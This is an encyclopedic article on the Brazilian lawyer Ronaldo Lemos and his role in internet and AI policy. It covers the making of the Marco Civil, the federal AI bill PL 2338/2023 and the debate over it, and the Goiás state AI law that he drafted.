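# Ronaldo Lemos on Brazilian AI regulation and technology policy

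## Ronaldo Lemos, the Marco Civil and Brazil's AI bill

Ronaldo Lemos is a Brazilian lawyer and writer who has worked on his country's internet policy since the early 2000s. He is best known for proposing the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out the rights of internet users in Brazil and the duties of the companies that serve them. More recently, he has been prominent in the debate over how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence. A federal AI bill, PL (*projeto de lei*) 2338/2023, has been before Congress since 2023. Lemos opposes it, chiefly because it is modeled on the European Union's AI Act.

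### Career and affiliations

Lemos studied law at the University of São Paulo, where he also earned his doctorate, and at Harvard. In Rio de Janeiro, he helped found the Center for Technology and Society at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a private university and research foundation, and directed it for about a decade. At the center, he led Creative Commons Brazil, which opened in 2004. Creative Commons publishes standard licences that authors can use to let others copy or adapt their work on stated terms, and Brazil was among the first countries to fit them to its own law. Gilberto Gil, the musician who was then minister of culture, supported the project.

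In 2013 Lemos and several colleagues from the FGV centre founded the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a non-profit that does research, teaches and argues for policies. He makes many of his arguments about AI in his weekly column for Folha de S.Paulo, one of Brazil's largest newspapers.

He has also practised technology law as a partner at the firm Pereira Neto Macedo. From 2017 the firm, the consultancy McKinsey and the telecommunications research centre CPqD carried out the study behind Brazil's national plan for the Internet of Things, the network of sensors and connected machines in farms, factories, hospitals and cities. The national development bank, BNDES, and the ministry responsible for science commissioned the study, and the government adopted the plan by decree in June 2019.

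In May 2020 Lemos became one of the first twenty members of the Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to remove or keep posts. Meta pays for the board through a trust, which is meant to keep the company from cutting off members whose rulings it dislikes.

Some of these roles connect him to companies with a stake in AI law. Meta builds AI models, so the bill would apply to it. A law firm with a technology practice advises businesses that new rules would bind. ITS Rio, which publishes the names of its funders, has taken money from technology companies and foundations. These ties are a reason to check his factual claims against other sources, as one would check those of the bill's supporters. They do not show that an interest lies behind any particular argument of his, and his preference for open licences and light rules is older than most of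 them.

### How Brazil made the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil began as an objection to a computer crime bill that Congress was considering in the mid-2000s, known by the name of its main Senate sponsor, Eduardo Azeredo. The bill's offences were broad, and critics feared that prosecutors could use them against people who copied music from a disc they owned or unlocked a phone. In May 2007 Lemos published an article arguing that Brazil should first establish civil rules for the internet and turn to criminal law only for what remained. At the time, he argued, no statute set out users' rights or defined when companies were liable for what users did. The later law takes its name from this argument, since *marco civil* means a civil framework as opposed to a criminal one.

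The proposal led to a partnership between Lemos's centre at FGV and the Ministry of Justice. For some time the public saw little of it, while the Azeredo crime bill passed the Senate in 2008. The turning point came in June 2009, when President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva told a free-software conference in Porto Alegre that the bill amounted to censorship. The ministry's Secretariat for Legislative Affairs, under Pedro Abramovay, then began working seriously on the civil framework.

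The ministry and the FGV team opened an online consultation on 29 October 2009. In the first round they published a paper of general principles and questions, without a draft law, and anyone could comment on it paragraph by paragraph for about seven weeks. The paper covered the rights of users, the responsibilities of companies and the tasks of government. It drew on ten internet principles adopted earlier that year by CGI.br, the committee of government, business, academic and civil-society representatives that steers the Brazilian internet. The team then turned the comments into a draft bill and put it online in April 2010 for a second round, which ran until the end of May. The two rounds drew roughly two thousand contributions in total.

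Under the April draft, a platform could become liable for a user's post once the person who felt wronged sent it a notice. Many commenters objected that companies would delete anything that drew a complaint, so the drafters required a court order instead. This rule became Article 19 of the law.

President Dilma Rousseff sent the bill to Congress in August 2011. From 2012 its progress depended largely on Alessandro Molon, its rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In Brazil the rapporteur writes the report on a bill and usually the version that goes to a vote. Telephone companies fought the article on net neutrality, which forbids providers to slow down or favour traffic according to its content, origin or service, and the Chamber repeatedly postponed the vote. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the United States had spied on Brazilians, including Rousseff.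 She then declared the bill urgent, which under the constitution blocks other business in the Chamber once a deadline has passed.

Molon negotiated the final version. It kept the neutrality rule but let the president set exceptions by decree after consulting CGI.br and the telecommunications regulator. The government gave up its demand that companies store Brazilians' data inside the country. The Chamber passed the bill on 25 March 2014 and the Senate on 22 April. Rousseff signed it the next day at an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo.

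Lemos can therefore take credit for the idea of a civil framework, and he shares credit with his FGV colleagues for designing the consultation and the first draft. The ministry ran the process and was responsible for the text, and Molon negotiated the compromises that got it through a hostile Chamber. Short biographies sometimes call Lemos the author of the Marco Civil, which gives him too much credit. But Brazil had written its own rules for a new technology through an open process, and other countries had taken notice, which gave Lemos a standard he could apply to later laws.

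### From a commission of jurists to a Senate vote

The AI bill began as a replacement for PL 21/2020, a short bill that the Chamber passed in September 2021. That earlier bill consisted mostly of principles and imposed few binding duties, and many lawyers and civil-society groups thought it too thin. In February 2022 the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, appointed a Commission of Jurists to write the replacement. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the eighteen-member commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. Lemos was not a member. The commission held hearings and took written submissions, but specialists did the drafting, whereas the Marco Civil team had asked the public what the law should cover before starting to write it.

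The commission reported in December 2022, and in May 2023 Pacheco introduced its draft as his own bill. The stated aims of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) were to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. Civil-society groups also wanted a strong law to prevent discrimination. In *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023), Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights organisations, warned that AI would entrench structural discrimination without duties of transparency and diversity from the design stage onward. The coalition argued that regulation could also support research and a more productive public administration, and disputed the claim that such duties hinder innovation.

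A temporary Senate committee on AI took over the bill. According to SEESP's *Nota Legislativa relacionada ao PL 2338/2023*, a briefing from a São Paulo engineers' union, the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, led a process with twelve public hearings, where specialists, companies, trade unions and civil-society organisations spoke. The hearings also covered industry's preferred alternatives. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 22ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists self-regulation and good practice as the subject of the hearing on 4 September 2024.

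Over these months the bill's stated purpose widened. Slides in CGI.br's *PL 2338/2023 sobre o desenvolvimento, implementação e uso de Sistemas de Inteligência* (2024) show that by July 2024 the first article also aimed to stimulate "responsible innovation". The title changed as well. Pacheco's version referred only to the use of AI, while the title the Chamber later received covers the development, promotion and ethical and responsible use of AI, centred on the human person. *Informativo Semanal* (2025), published by Abinee, the association of Brazil's electrical and electronics industry, gives the later title in full. New aims in the opening article do not by themselves lighten any duty, but they do show that the drafters knew of the objection about innovation well before the vote.

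The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 without a roll call. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 21, de 2020* is the official record of the older bill, which the Senate handled together with Pacheco's. It shows that senators were still proposing amendments to the committee's text on the day of the vote, when the numbering had already reached 244. A few days earlier, in committee, Gomes had made an important concession by removing the systems social networks use to select and recommend content from the list of high-risk uses.

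### What the bill contains

The bill's risk-based rules grow stricter with the harm that a use of AI could cause, from few duties at the lowest level to a ban at the highest. The level depends on the use as well as the technology. According to Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing Brazilian news outlet, facial recognition may count as low-risk when it unlocks a phone and as high-risk when it is used for mass surveillance of public spaces. The bill provides for continual reassessment of these levels.

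The top category covers uses that the bill prohibits, including systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others, systems that exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable groups, government scoring of citizens' social behaviour, predictions based on personality or past conduct that a given person will commit a crime, tools for producing child sexual abuse material, and autonomous weapons. The police may use real-time facial recognition in public places only in listed situations, such as the search for a missing person.

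The next category is high-risk systems, whose errors could seriously harm people or their rights. It includes AI used in selecting students or job applicants, deciding who receives a public benefit, diagnosing illness, assisting judges, controlling electricity or water supply, or driving vehicles on public roads. Companies that develop or use such systems must test them, keep records, act against discriminatory results and provide for human supervision. They must also carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of the risks to fundamental rights and of the steps taken to reduce them, and publish its conclusions.

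The bill gives everyone the right to know when they are dealing with an AI system, along with rights to privacy and to protection from unlawful discrimination. People affected by a high-risk system may also demand an explanation of the decision, contest it and ask for a human to review it. For instance, if an AI system turned down an applicant for a public benefit, the applicant could ask for the main reasons and have an official look at the case again.

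The bill creates a national system of AI regulation and governance to enforce its rules. The data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates the system, and existing regulators, such as those for health or banking, remain responsible for their own sectors. Fines can reach 50 million reais per violation or, for a company, 2% of its group's revenue in Brazil. The authorities can also set up regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision and adapted rules. A separate chapter on copyright would require AI developers to pay rights holders, as Caldero (2026) reports in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*.

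The bill clearly resembles the EU AI Act in its prohibited uses, its high-risk list and its special duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Its rights for affected people draw more on Brazilian law, extending the country's 2018 data protection law, which already lets people ask for a review of automated decisions.

### The bill in the Chamber

When the Senate voted, Brasil de Fato quoted Paula Guedes, of the AI working group of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, on the urgency of approving the law. Two years later, Brazil still has not enacted it. The Senate sent the text to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Chamber set up a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee was holding meetings in September 2025 and was due to vote in May 2026.

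The Chamber did not vote in May, and on 9 June its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) gives Motta's reasons: Ribeiro had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber had yet to talk to the Senate. Those talks matter because the bill must return to the Senate if the Chamber amends it, and without an agreement the senators can restore their own version. In July, Congress put the matter off until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in August, in the middle of the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By 1 October the Chamber had attached 37 other proposals to the bill,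 according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

The bill was still stalled in the Chamber after the elections, the columnist Matheus Leitão wrote on 23 November. Leitão (2026), in *Após agro, Bíblia e bala, Congresso ganha a bancada das big techs*, blames a group of deputies aligned with the large platforms. He says they plan to delay the vote as long as possible and then strip the bill of substance, leaving risk levels and copyright to later regulation. This is his interpretation, and Motta's reasons would explain much of the delay without it.

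Leitão named a second bill that the same group was holding up, PL 4675/2025, on competition in digital markets. The Chamber passed that bill ten days later, on 3 December, and sent it to the Senate (Câmara dos Deputados, *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*), so the group cannot always block the bills it delays.

As of early December 2026, the Senate has approved PL 2338/2023, but the Chamber has not voted on it. Until the Chamber acts, AI in Brazil falls under general law: the data protection law, the consumer code, the Marco Civil and, during campaigns, the rules of the Superior Electoral Court.

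## His case against the AI bill and the replies to it

Lemos set out his objections most fully in an April 2024 newspaper column and in testimony to the Senate that September. Both addressed drafts of the bill, and the Senate changed some of what he objected to before passing its text in December.

### The column and the testimony

In early April 2024 the Senate planned to pass the bill by the end of the month. In his Folha column of 9 April, *What is Brazil's Vision for Artificial Intelligence?*, Lemos (2024) thought this far too soon. The bill followed the EU AI Act, and he doubted that rules designed for Europe would suit Brazil. No one could yet know how they worked in Europe either, since the Act would not fully apply until 2026. He also complained that lawyers had dominated the drafting, while businesses, scientists and civil society had had little chance to contribute. In his view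 the country first had to decide what it wanted from AI, and it had time to do so because the electoral court had already made rules on deepfakes for that year's elections.

The Senate's AI committee heard Lemos by video on 4 September. The hearing transcript, Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024), shows five witnesses: Lemos, another lawyer, a data-policy centre in Washington and two industry associations. All five wanted changes to the draft.

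Lemos told the senators that Brazil had copied Europe's controls on risk but left out Europe's measures to make its industry competitive. He wanted a law with three pillars: risk, work and competition. The work pillar meant training Brazilians and raising productivity, while the competition pillar included both preventing a few companies from dominating AI and helping Brazilian industry and agriculture compete abroad. The draft dealt only with risk, so he compared it to a football team of only defenders, which cannot win.

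He also cited Gabriele Mazzini, who helped write the European law and who, by Lemos's account, visited Brazil and told newspapers there that the country should not copy it. But Lemos called the European law important and well made, and he accepted risk as a proper part of a Brazilian law. He thought the bill's burden excessive in health, but otherwise he objected mainly to what the bill lacked.

### ITS Rio's proposal to drop the risk tiers

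His institute, ITS Rio, went further in a 2024 technical note for the office of the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes. *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* recommends abandoning risk tiers fixed in advance. ITS Rio argued that legislators cannot foresee how people will use AI. It also found that the draft defined risk in three overlapping and potentially conflicting ways: by the features of a use, by its field and by a company's place in the supply chain. Under its proposal, each sector would regularly review its uses of AI and set the level of risk, and the resulting duties, based on evidence.

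The note also proposes three parts for the law: competitiveness (which includes jobs), risk control and support for innovation. These differ slightly from Lemos's pillars. Lemos spoke to the senators as a director of ITS Rio, but he did not ask them to abandon the tiers.

Ana Frazão, a law professor who sat on the Commission of Jurists, defends the fixed list. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence in Brazil* (2024), she acknowledges the criticism that broad categories such as health can catch too much or too little. She explains that the commission chose them anyway because developers need to know in advance which rules apply, and because a looser test would lead to endless disputes over interpretation. The commission also favoured precaution where harm could be serious.

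With a list, a harmless tool in a listed field carries heavy duties until someone exempts it, while grading by sector may leave a dangerous tool in use for months or years before the regulator reaches it. The Senate committee held a hearing on this subject on 1 July 2024 (Senado Federal, *Pauta da 17ª Reunião*, 2024). The Senate kept the tiers but let regulators revise the list later, which partly meets ITS Rio's position.

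### An example: AI in hospital triage

Suppose a public hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, based on their symptoms and vital signs. The 2023 bill, which Frazão quotes at length, classifies as high-risk any system that sets priorities for emergency services, including medical assistance. It also lists health-sector applications in general, so the triage software would be high-risk on either ground.

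The text the Senate passed keeps emergency priorities on the list but narrows the health entry to tools that assist diagnosis or medical procedures and pose a relevant risk to patients. Triage software would still be on the list, but appointment-booking software would not.

The developer would have to test the software for errors and discrimination. For example, it might rank women with heart attacks too low because their symptoms differ from those most common in the training data. The developer and the hospital would keep records, and a nurse would need the power to overrule the ranking. An algorithmic impact assessment would follow, and its conclusions would be public. Patients could ask why the system ranked them as it did and have a person review the ranking, but in an emergency department these rights would help little unless someone responded within minutes.

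Lemos saw a conflict between the bill and the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), which the federal government had presented in July 2024. The plan provides for about 23 billion reais of spending over four years, more than half of it for innovation in companies, and promotes AI in public services, including health. He told the senators that the plan and the bill seemed to come from different countries, since the plan encouraged AI in health and the bill subjected it to excessive scrutiny. He said Congress should have waited for the plan and written the law to fit it.

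But a government can pay for a tool and still require tests, as it does with vaccines. Anvisa, the health regulator, already has rules for medical software, so the developer might need its approval even without an AI law. Funding and regulation would conflict if the new duties repeated Anvisa's or cost so much that hospitals gave up useful projects. Lemos gave the senators no example of either.

Some speakers in the Chamber later wanted stricter rules for health care. In *Audiências públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*, Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça (2025) record one proposal to allow AI in health care only after formal proof that it works, and another for digital bioethics committees similar to those that review medical research.

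### Is the bill a copy?

Laura Schertel Mendes, the commission's rapporteur, defended the bill with Kira in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (Mendes and Kira, 2023). They acknowledged that it "mirrors the EU AI Act in many aspects", including its definition of AI, approach to risk, list of high-risk uses and bans. But they rejected the idea that it was a legal transplant, because it gives individuals enforceable rights, such as the right to contest a decision, and has its own rules on liability for damage.

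In July 2025, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) went further in a Folha article, *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, denying that the Senate's text is in any way a copy. They point out that Gomes produced four substitute versions after public hearings. They describe the European law as more than 200 pages of detailed rules under central supervision, and argue that Brazil's text is less prescriptive and relies on existing sector agencies.

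The difference in supervision is smaller than they suggest, because EU countries may also divide the work among several authorities. As an example of how the laws differ, they note that AI for irrigating crops would need no impact assessment in Brazil, while a system that decides who receives social assistance would face strict duties. But the EU AI Act makes much the same distinction. They also say that Brazil regulates AI after the fact, but the bans and the duties for high-risk systems apply before anyone is harmed.

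The bill therefore has a European structure with substantial Brazilian additions. "Copy" is too strong for the December 2024 version. Lemos was more accurate when he told the senators that Brazil was copying the "matrix" of the European model.

Other witnesses at the September hearing complained more specifically that the draft copied duties from the European law without its exceptions. The lawyer Luis Fernando Prado told the Senado Federal committee that the European law exempts systems still in testing and makes allowances for open-source software. The Brazilian draft also required a written risk assessment of every AI system, which companies had to keep for five years. Prado found no such express duty in the European law. The Senate addressed some of these complaints before the vote, and its final text exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market and makes the preliminary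 assessment voluntary for most systems.

Lemos's point about what Brazil failed to copy is weaker. The EU AI Act contains measures for innovation, including regulatory sandboxes and help for small companies, but most of the EU's money for AI research and computing comes from separate programmes. Brazil similarly keeps its investment plan, the PBIA, separate from its bill. In a University of Brasília dissertation, Hungria treats the bill, the plan and the older national AI strategy as parts of one system. Lemos can still argue that the parts fit together badly, but the lack of an investment programme in the bill does not set Brazil apart from Europe.

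### Was participation thin?

Congress has held many more hearings since Lemos's column. The Senate committee held about twelve. Rodrigues and colleagues count another twelve in the Chamber between May and September 2025, but the deputies used the first only to settle their work plan. The list also omits an extraordinary public hearing on 10 September, recorded in Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). That makes about two dozen hearings with outside speakers in the two houses. Regional seminars followed from October 2025.

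Business had plenty of opportunity to speak in the Chamber. Companies and their associations made up 33.1% of the speakers, government 27.7%, civil society 21.6% and the technical and scientific community 15%. At the hearing on competitiveness, two-thirds of the speakers came from business and the rest from government. These figures come from Data Privacy Brasil, which Bruno Bioni, a defender of the bill, helps to direct, but anyone can check them against the Chamber's published lists.

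Lemos, however, was judging the process against the Marco Civil's open online consultation. A hearing reaches only the people the committee invites and those who follow its work. Lemos told the senators that most Brazilians, including many people in technology, did not know about the debate. He offered no survey to support this, but the fact that two dozen hearings were held does not disprove it.

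ITS Rio had more specific complaints. Gomes released his new draft on 24 April 2024, and the institute finished its comments on 8 May, only two weeks later. It also objected that the Senate, unlike Brazil's central bank after its consultations, never explained which suggestions it had accepted or why. The IAB, a national institute of lawyers, likewise asked for diverse participation and a more mature debate before Congress legislated, so the complaint was not limited to people who thought lawyers had too much influence.

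Lemos also accused the Senate of withholding the written submissions to its public consultation until someone filed a request under the freedom of information law. The presiding senator thanked him but did not address the point. If Lemos is right, people could not see what others had proposed while the Senate was rewriting the text, a serious fault in a consultation. The Chamber has done better, and Rodrigues and colleagues praise it for publishing its hearings in video and text.

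In his column, he mentioned approvingly that Europe had taken four years to draft its law. Brazil has now taken longer, counting from February 2022, when the Commission of Jurists began work. But in the later stages, the public had no role in drafting comparable to its role in the Marco Civil.

### Does the bill burden innovation?

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), which audits public policy for Congress, gave Lemos his best outside support. In ruling 616/2024, published a few days before his column, the court criticised the bill for stressing AI's dangers more than its responsible development. Lemos quotes its warning that disproportionate rules could lead to "excessive time and money spent" on compliance instead of technology. According to ITS Rio, the court saw the same danger to innovation in both main AI bills then before Congress and preferred an agile method similar to Britain's.

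The TCU had no commercial interest in the outcome, which gives its opinion some weight. But that opinion was a prediction, and neither Lemos nor ITS Rio quotes any measured cost from the ruling. The court also wrote before Gomes released his draft of 24 April, so its criticism cannot be assumed to apply to the text the Senate passed eight months later.

ITS Rio wrote in its note that, according to the EU's impact assessment, high-risk uses consume 4–5% of "available investment". This describes the figure loosely. In the 2021 assessment, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to 4–5% of investment in *high-risk* AI, and it expected only 5–15% of all AI applications to be high-risk. If investment is spread in the same proportions, the cost is at most 0.75% of all investment in AI (5% of 15%). For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, the Commission estimated the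 cost at €6,000 to €7,000.

The note also leaves out the Commission's estimate that checking compliance could cost up to another 2–5% of investment in high-risk systems, which would have helped its case. The average is also a poor guide to costs for the companies that worry ITS Rio most. If a start-up sells a cheap system and much of the compliance cost is fixed, that cost takes a larger share of its budget than of a big competitor's. ITS Rio fears that successful start-ups would then sell themselves to large companies. This is plausible, but the European average doesn't show whether it would happen, and the note doesn't estimate the cost of complying with Brazil's own rules.

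Frazão, one of the drafters, reverses the argument about large companies. She contends that a lack of rules protects the companies already in the market, because newcomers hesitate to invest while the law is uncertain and careful companies must compete with careless ones. She adds that if regulation does prevent some innovations that violate people's rights, the loss is justified. Bioni and colleagues cite Pix, Brazil's popular instant-payment system, as an innovation that developed under strong regulation. Pix is a poor comparison, though, because the central bank built and runs it and required the large banks to join, whereas the AI bill mostly places duties on systems that others must pay to develop.

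Neither side has shown how the bill would affect investment in Brazil. The evidence is stronger for treating small companies more lightly than for removing the duties on high-risk systems.

### Which of his demands did the Senate meet?

The Senate added some of the positive measures that Lemos wanted. The text provides for regulatory sandboxes and requires the authorities to work with the labour ministry on guidelines to limit job losses and encourage training. These guidelines are a start on the pillar on work he wanted, though they are much weaker than a funded training programme.

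He got less on competition. Bioni and colleagues, who defend the bill, conceded this in July 2025 when they listed the improvements they wanted from the Chamber: a stronger role for Cade, the competition authority, against monopolies; money for digital literacy; support for research and open systems; and a compulsory periodic review of the PBIA. All but the review resemble demands that Lemos or ITS Rio had made the year before. The two sides agree more about what Brazil should promote than their articles suggest, and disagree mainly about how strictly the law should control risk.

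Congress has since dealt with some of these subjects in other bills. Sobreira (2026) reported in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that in June 2026 the Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, sought priority for a separate bill to encourage data-centre investment but refused to put the incentives in the AI bill. The digital-markets bill that the Chamber passed in December could place Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special competition rules, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026).

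Lemos wanted one law to cover all three pillars. Marcos Pontes, the senator who had invited him to testify, argued at the same hearing for a lean AI law that left other subjects to other laws. So far Congress has taken Pontes's approach. Separate bills can still enact what Lemos asked for, but each needs its own majority, and the risk rules could become law without the rest.

### The European delay

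A delay in the EU has strengthened Lemos's warning about an untested law. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk systems before they had taken effect, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties are the part of the European model that matters most to the Brazilian dispute. They were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law.

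The EU's bans took effect in February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models that August, so Brazil can already learn from those parts of the law. The delay to the high-risk duties does not show that they do harm, since one reason for it was that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready. That is a warning for Brazil, whose regulators would have to write much of the detail themselves.

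Even if the EU keeps to its new dates, it may take several years before anyone can measure the effects of its rules, and Brazilian hospitals, employers and public agencies will go on using AI in the meantime. The Senate's text partly addresses this problem, because most of its duties would begin only about two years after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, they would start in early 2029, after both European dates. Brazil would still choose its rules before seeing Europe's in operation, but it would have some time to correct them.

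## His alternative, from the Goiás AI law to energy and training data

In May 2025, much of what Lemos had asked for became law in only one state, Goiás, a farming region that surrounds most of the federal capital. Its AI law promotes the technology more than it restrains it. Lemos led the drafting, which drew on a consultation that ITS Rio ran with Abranet, an association of Brazilian internet companies. The official text, Estado de Goiás' *Lei Complementar nº 205, de 19 de maio de 2025* (2025), lists the governor, Ronaldo Caiado, as its author.

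In *Goiás Approves the 1st Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Act*, his Folha column from the day before Caiado signed the law, Lemos (2025) presented it as an original model suited to Brazil's capacities and interests. Article 76 recalls his complaint that lawyers had dominated the federal drafting. It forbids the state to form single-profession committees on AI legislation, such as committees made up only of lawyers.

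### What the Goiás law provides

The law's most distinctive rule is its preference for open models, meaning trained models that their developers publish so that others can run them on their own computers, study them and retrain them. Under Article 4, the state government must prefer open software and open models in all public AI projects unless the agency responsible gives a technical justification. An agency buying a closed product must also show in a preliminary study that no open model exists or that none is good enough (Article 15), and it must submit the exception to the state's AI ethics council beforehand (Article 57).

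If the traffic department wanted a chatbot to answer questions about driving licences, an open model would let it keep drivers' data on state servers, retrain the model on its own documents and change contractors without starting again. The department would also need machines and skilled staff, which a closed service includes in its price. But the law does not define an open model. A model might qualify even if its developer published it but kept the training data secret, and auditors could not then check what it was trained on.

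Article 6 lets companies develop, sell and use AI for any lawful purpose and allows the state to intervene only in exceptional cases. The law also creates two regulatory sandboxes. One is general and gives extra weight to projects that use open models. The other is for autonomous agents, AI systems that act without continuous human supervision and may take actions such as making payments. Companies testing agents must set limits in advance, obtain users' informed consent and be able to shut the agent down immediately. Federal data protection and consumer law still apply inside both sandboxes because a state can relax only its own rules.

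The chapters on education come closest to the work pillar that Lemos had described to the Senate. State schools are to teach AI as an elective or within other subjects, and the education department must publish yearly results. The government must also do a study to identify workers whose jobs are affected by automation and plan how to get them back into work.

To attract data centres, the state may offer tax breaks and priority in environmental licensing. The centres should favour renewable energy, especially biomethane, which is made from farm waste and other organic matter and can replace natural gas. A state computing centre, planned with the Federal University of Goiás, is to give researchers, students and small companies access to powerful computers, free or through partnerships.

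The ethics council, NEI-IA, advises on all this, supervises the sandboxes and reports on how far agencies follow the preference for open models. It is part of the governor's General Secretariat of Government, whose representative chairs it.

### Risk and individual rights

Unlike the federal bill, the Goiás law has no list of high-risk uses. Article 2 forbids public authorities to presume that a lawful technology is risky while it is still in development or not yet in use. An official who suspects that a new hiring tool will discriminate would therefore need evidence before acting. This protection ends once employers start using the tool, but Article 7 still allows audits only when they are "absolutely necessary".

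Yet the law does regulate some private products. Agents outside the sandbox must disclose that they are artificial, operate under human supervision and undergo regular independent audits. Makers of devices with built-in AI, from medical equipment to vehicles, must explain the system's limits to users and provide security updates. Devices in critical areas such as health and transport also need independent audits. These duties resemble risk-based regulation, although the law doesn't use the term. Unlike the federal bill, the law sets no fines for breaching them.

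Under the Goiás law, people subject to automated decisions have a right to know that a machine is deciding and for what purpose. If the decision significantly affects them, they can also learn the facts it relied on, but not the system's rules or reasoning. These rights do not apply when a human makes the final decision, even if AI informed it. A bank could avoid them by having an employee approve each credit score. Federal data protection law would still apply, but the state law would add little protection for the bank's customers.

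The Goiás law provides stronger guarantees for public services. Citizens can demand reasons, contest a decision and have a human decide the appeal. For services that the government classifies as essential, a human must review the decision before it takes effect. The law can therefore protect people earlier than the federal bill, which gives them a right to request a review.

If a state hospital used the software that ranks emergency patients, the agency would have to prefer an open model and tell patients about the AI within limits set by the health department. If the government classified emergency care as essential, a nurse would have to check any automated decision before it took effect. Unlike the federal bill, the Goiás law would not require anyone to test the software for bias in advance or publish an impact assessment. In a private hospital with no public contract, patients would not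 have the rights that apply in public services, and if a nurse made the final decision, they would also lose the general right to information.

The law is weakest on discrimination. Article 8 bans unlawful discrimination but allows statistical risk analysis in insurance, credit, health and public security if the evidence supports it. The only grounds it excludes absolutely are ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and gender. The list omits disability and age, although other Brazilian laws protect people on both grounds.

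### Was it the first, and may a state legislate on AI?

Ceará enacted an AI law before Goiás did. Its Law 17.611, of August 2021, set out responsibilities and guidelines for AI systems in the state. That law was much shorter than the Goiás law, so Lemos would have a better case if he called the Goiás law Brazil's first broad programme for promoting AI.

In *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205*, Goiás attorney general Arruda Oliveira (2025) defends the state's AI law as constitutional. Brazilian states share power with the federal government over education, technology, consumer protection and the environment, and he argues that the law stays within those subjects. It does not regulate civil liability, which is reserved for Congress. He adds that the Supreme Federal Court (STF) presumes state laws valid when no federal law conflicts with them, and that the Goiás law would survive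 a later national AI law.

This works well for schools, public purchasing and research grants, but less well for the duties on private products. The constitution also reserves legislation on information technology and, since 2022, personal data protection for the federal government, and the attorney general addresses neither. He says the law creates no general regime for AI, but its rules for agents and devices bind private developers. If Congress passes general rules on a subject where states can also legislate, those rules suspend any state rule that contradicts them. A court could therefore strike down or suspend the duties on private products and leave most of the programme in place.

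### The critics

Bioni and colleagues made the main case against the law in their July 2025 article defending the federal bill. They call the Goiás law deregulation and compare it to Texas's strategy for attracting Silicon Valley companies. They argue that it puts developers' rights before those of the people AI affects, tries to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing power for Brazilian users, and leaves enforcement to a body open to political interference. They warn that under a national version Brazil would supply data and natural resources while importing systems that suit it badly, and they cite faulty facial recognition already in use in Goiás as an example.

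Some of this criticism is unfair. The critics quote the law as focusing on the "rights of developers and operators", but the chapter's title also names users and non-users. The planned computing centre would serve Brazilian researchers and small companies, though nothing obliges a private data centre to share its capacity. The criticism of the council is sound and could have gone further, because the council is mainly advisory and cannot fine anyone. *Inovação tecnológica em Goiás*, an academic study that otherwise welcomes the law, also calls for independent oversight and finds that the law lacks concrete means of carrying out and evaluating its policies.

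The speed of the vote also drew criticism. In *Candidato à Presidência, Caiado transformou Goiás em laboratório de leis*, written for the news agency Agência Pública, Costa (2026) reported that the state passed this law and another on a subject still before Congress in under 48 hours each, without debate. She links the projects to the interests of Google and Amazon. The assembly approved the law unanimously, according to *IA com sotaque goiano*, an opinion article in O Popular that supports it.

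The assembly moved too fast by the standard Lemos had applied to the Senate. The consultation by ITS Rio and Abranet is a partial defence, but an institute and an industry association cannot replace debate among elected legislators. The link to the technology companies is less clear. Data-centre incentives could benefit both Google and Amazon, but a strict preference for open models would make it harder for Google to sell the state its closed models.

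### What Goiás has done since

The council had until mid-August 2025, 90 days after the law's publication, to adopt its rules of procedure, but it still had no members by then. The governor appointed them two months later, in Estado de Goiás' *Decreto de 15 de outubro de 2025* (2025).

The decree names ten full members and ten substitutes. Five full members represent state departments or the federal university's AI centre, one comes from a business association, one holds the civil-society seat and three are AI specialists. The law calls for a balance of men and women, but only one full member appears to be a woman, judging by the names.

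One specialist seat on the council went to Fabro Steibel, with Celina Bottino as his substitute. Both were directors of ITS Rio, although the decree does not give their affiliation. Their experience is relevant, and Steibel has only one vote in ten, but the law reserves these seats for independent researchers or specialists. Having directors of Lemos's institute on the council makes it less independent of Lemos, who led the drafting of the law.

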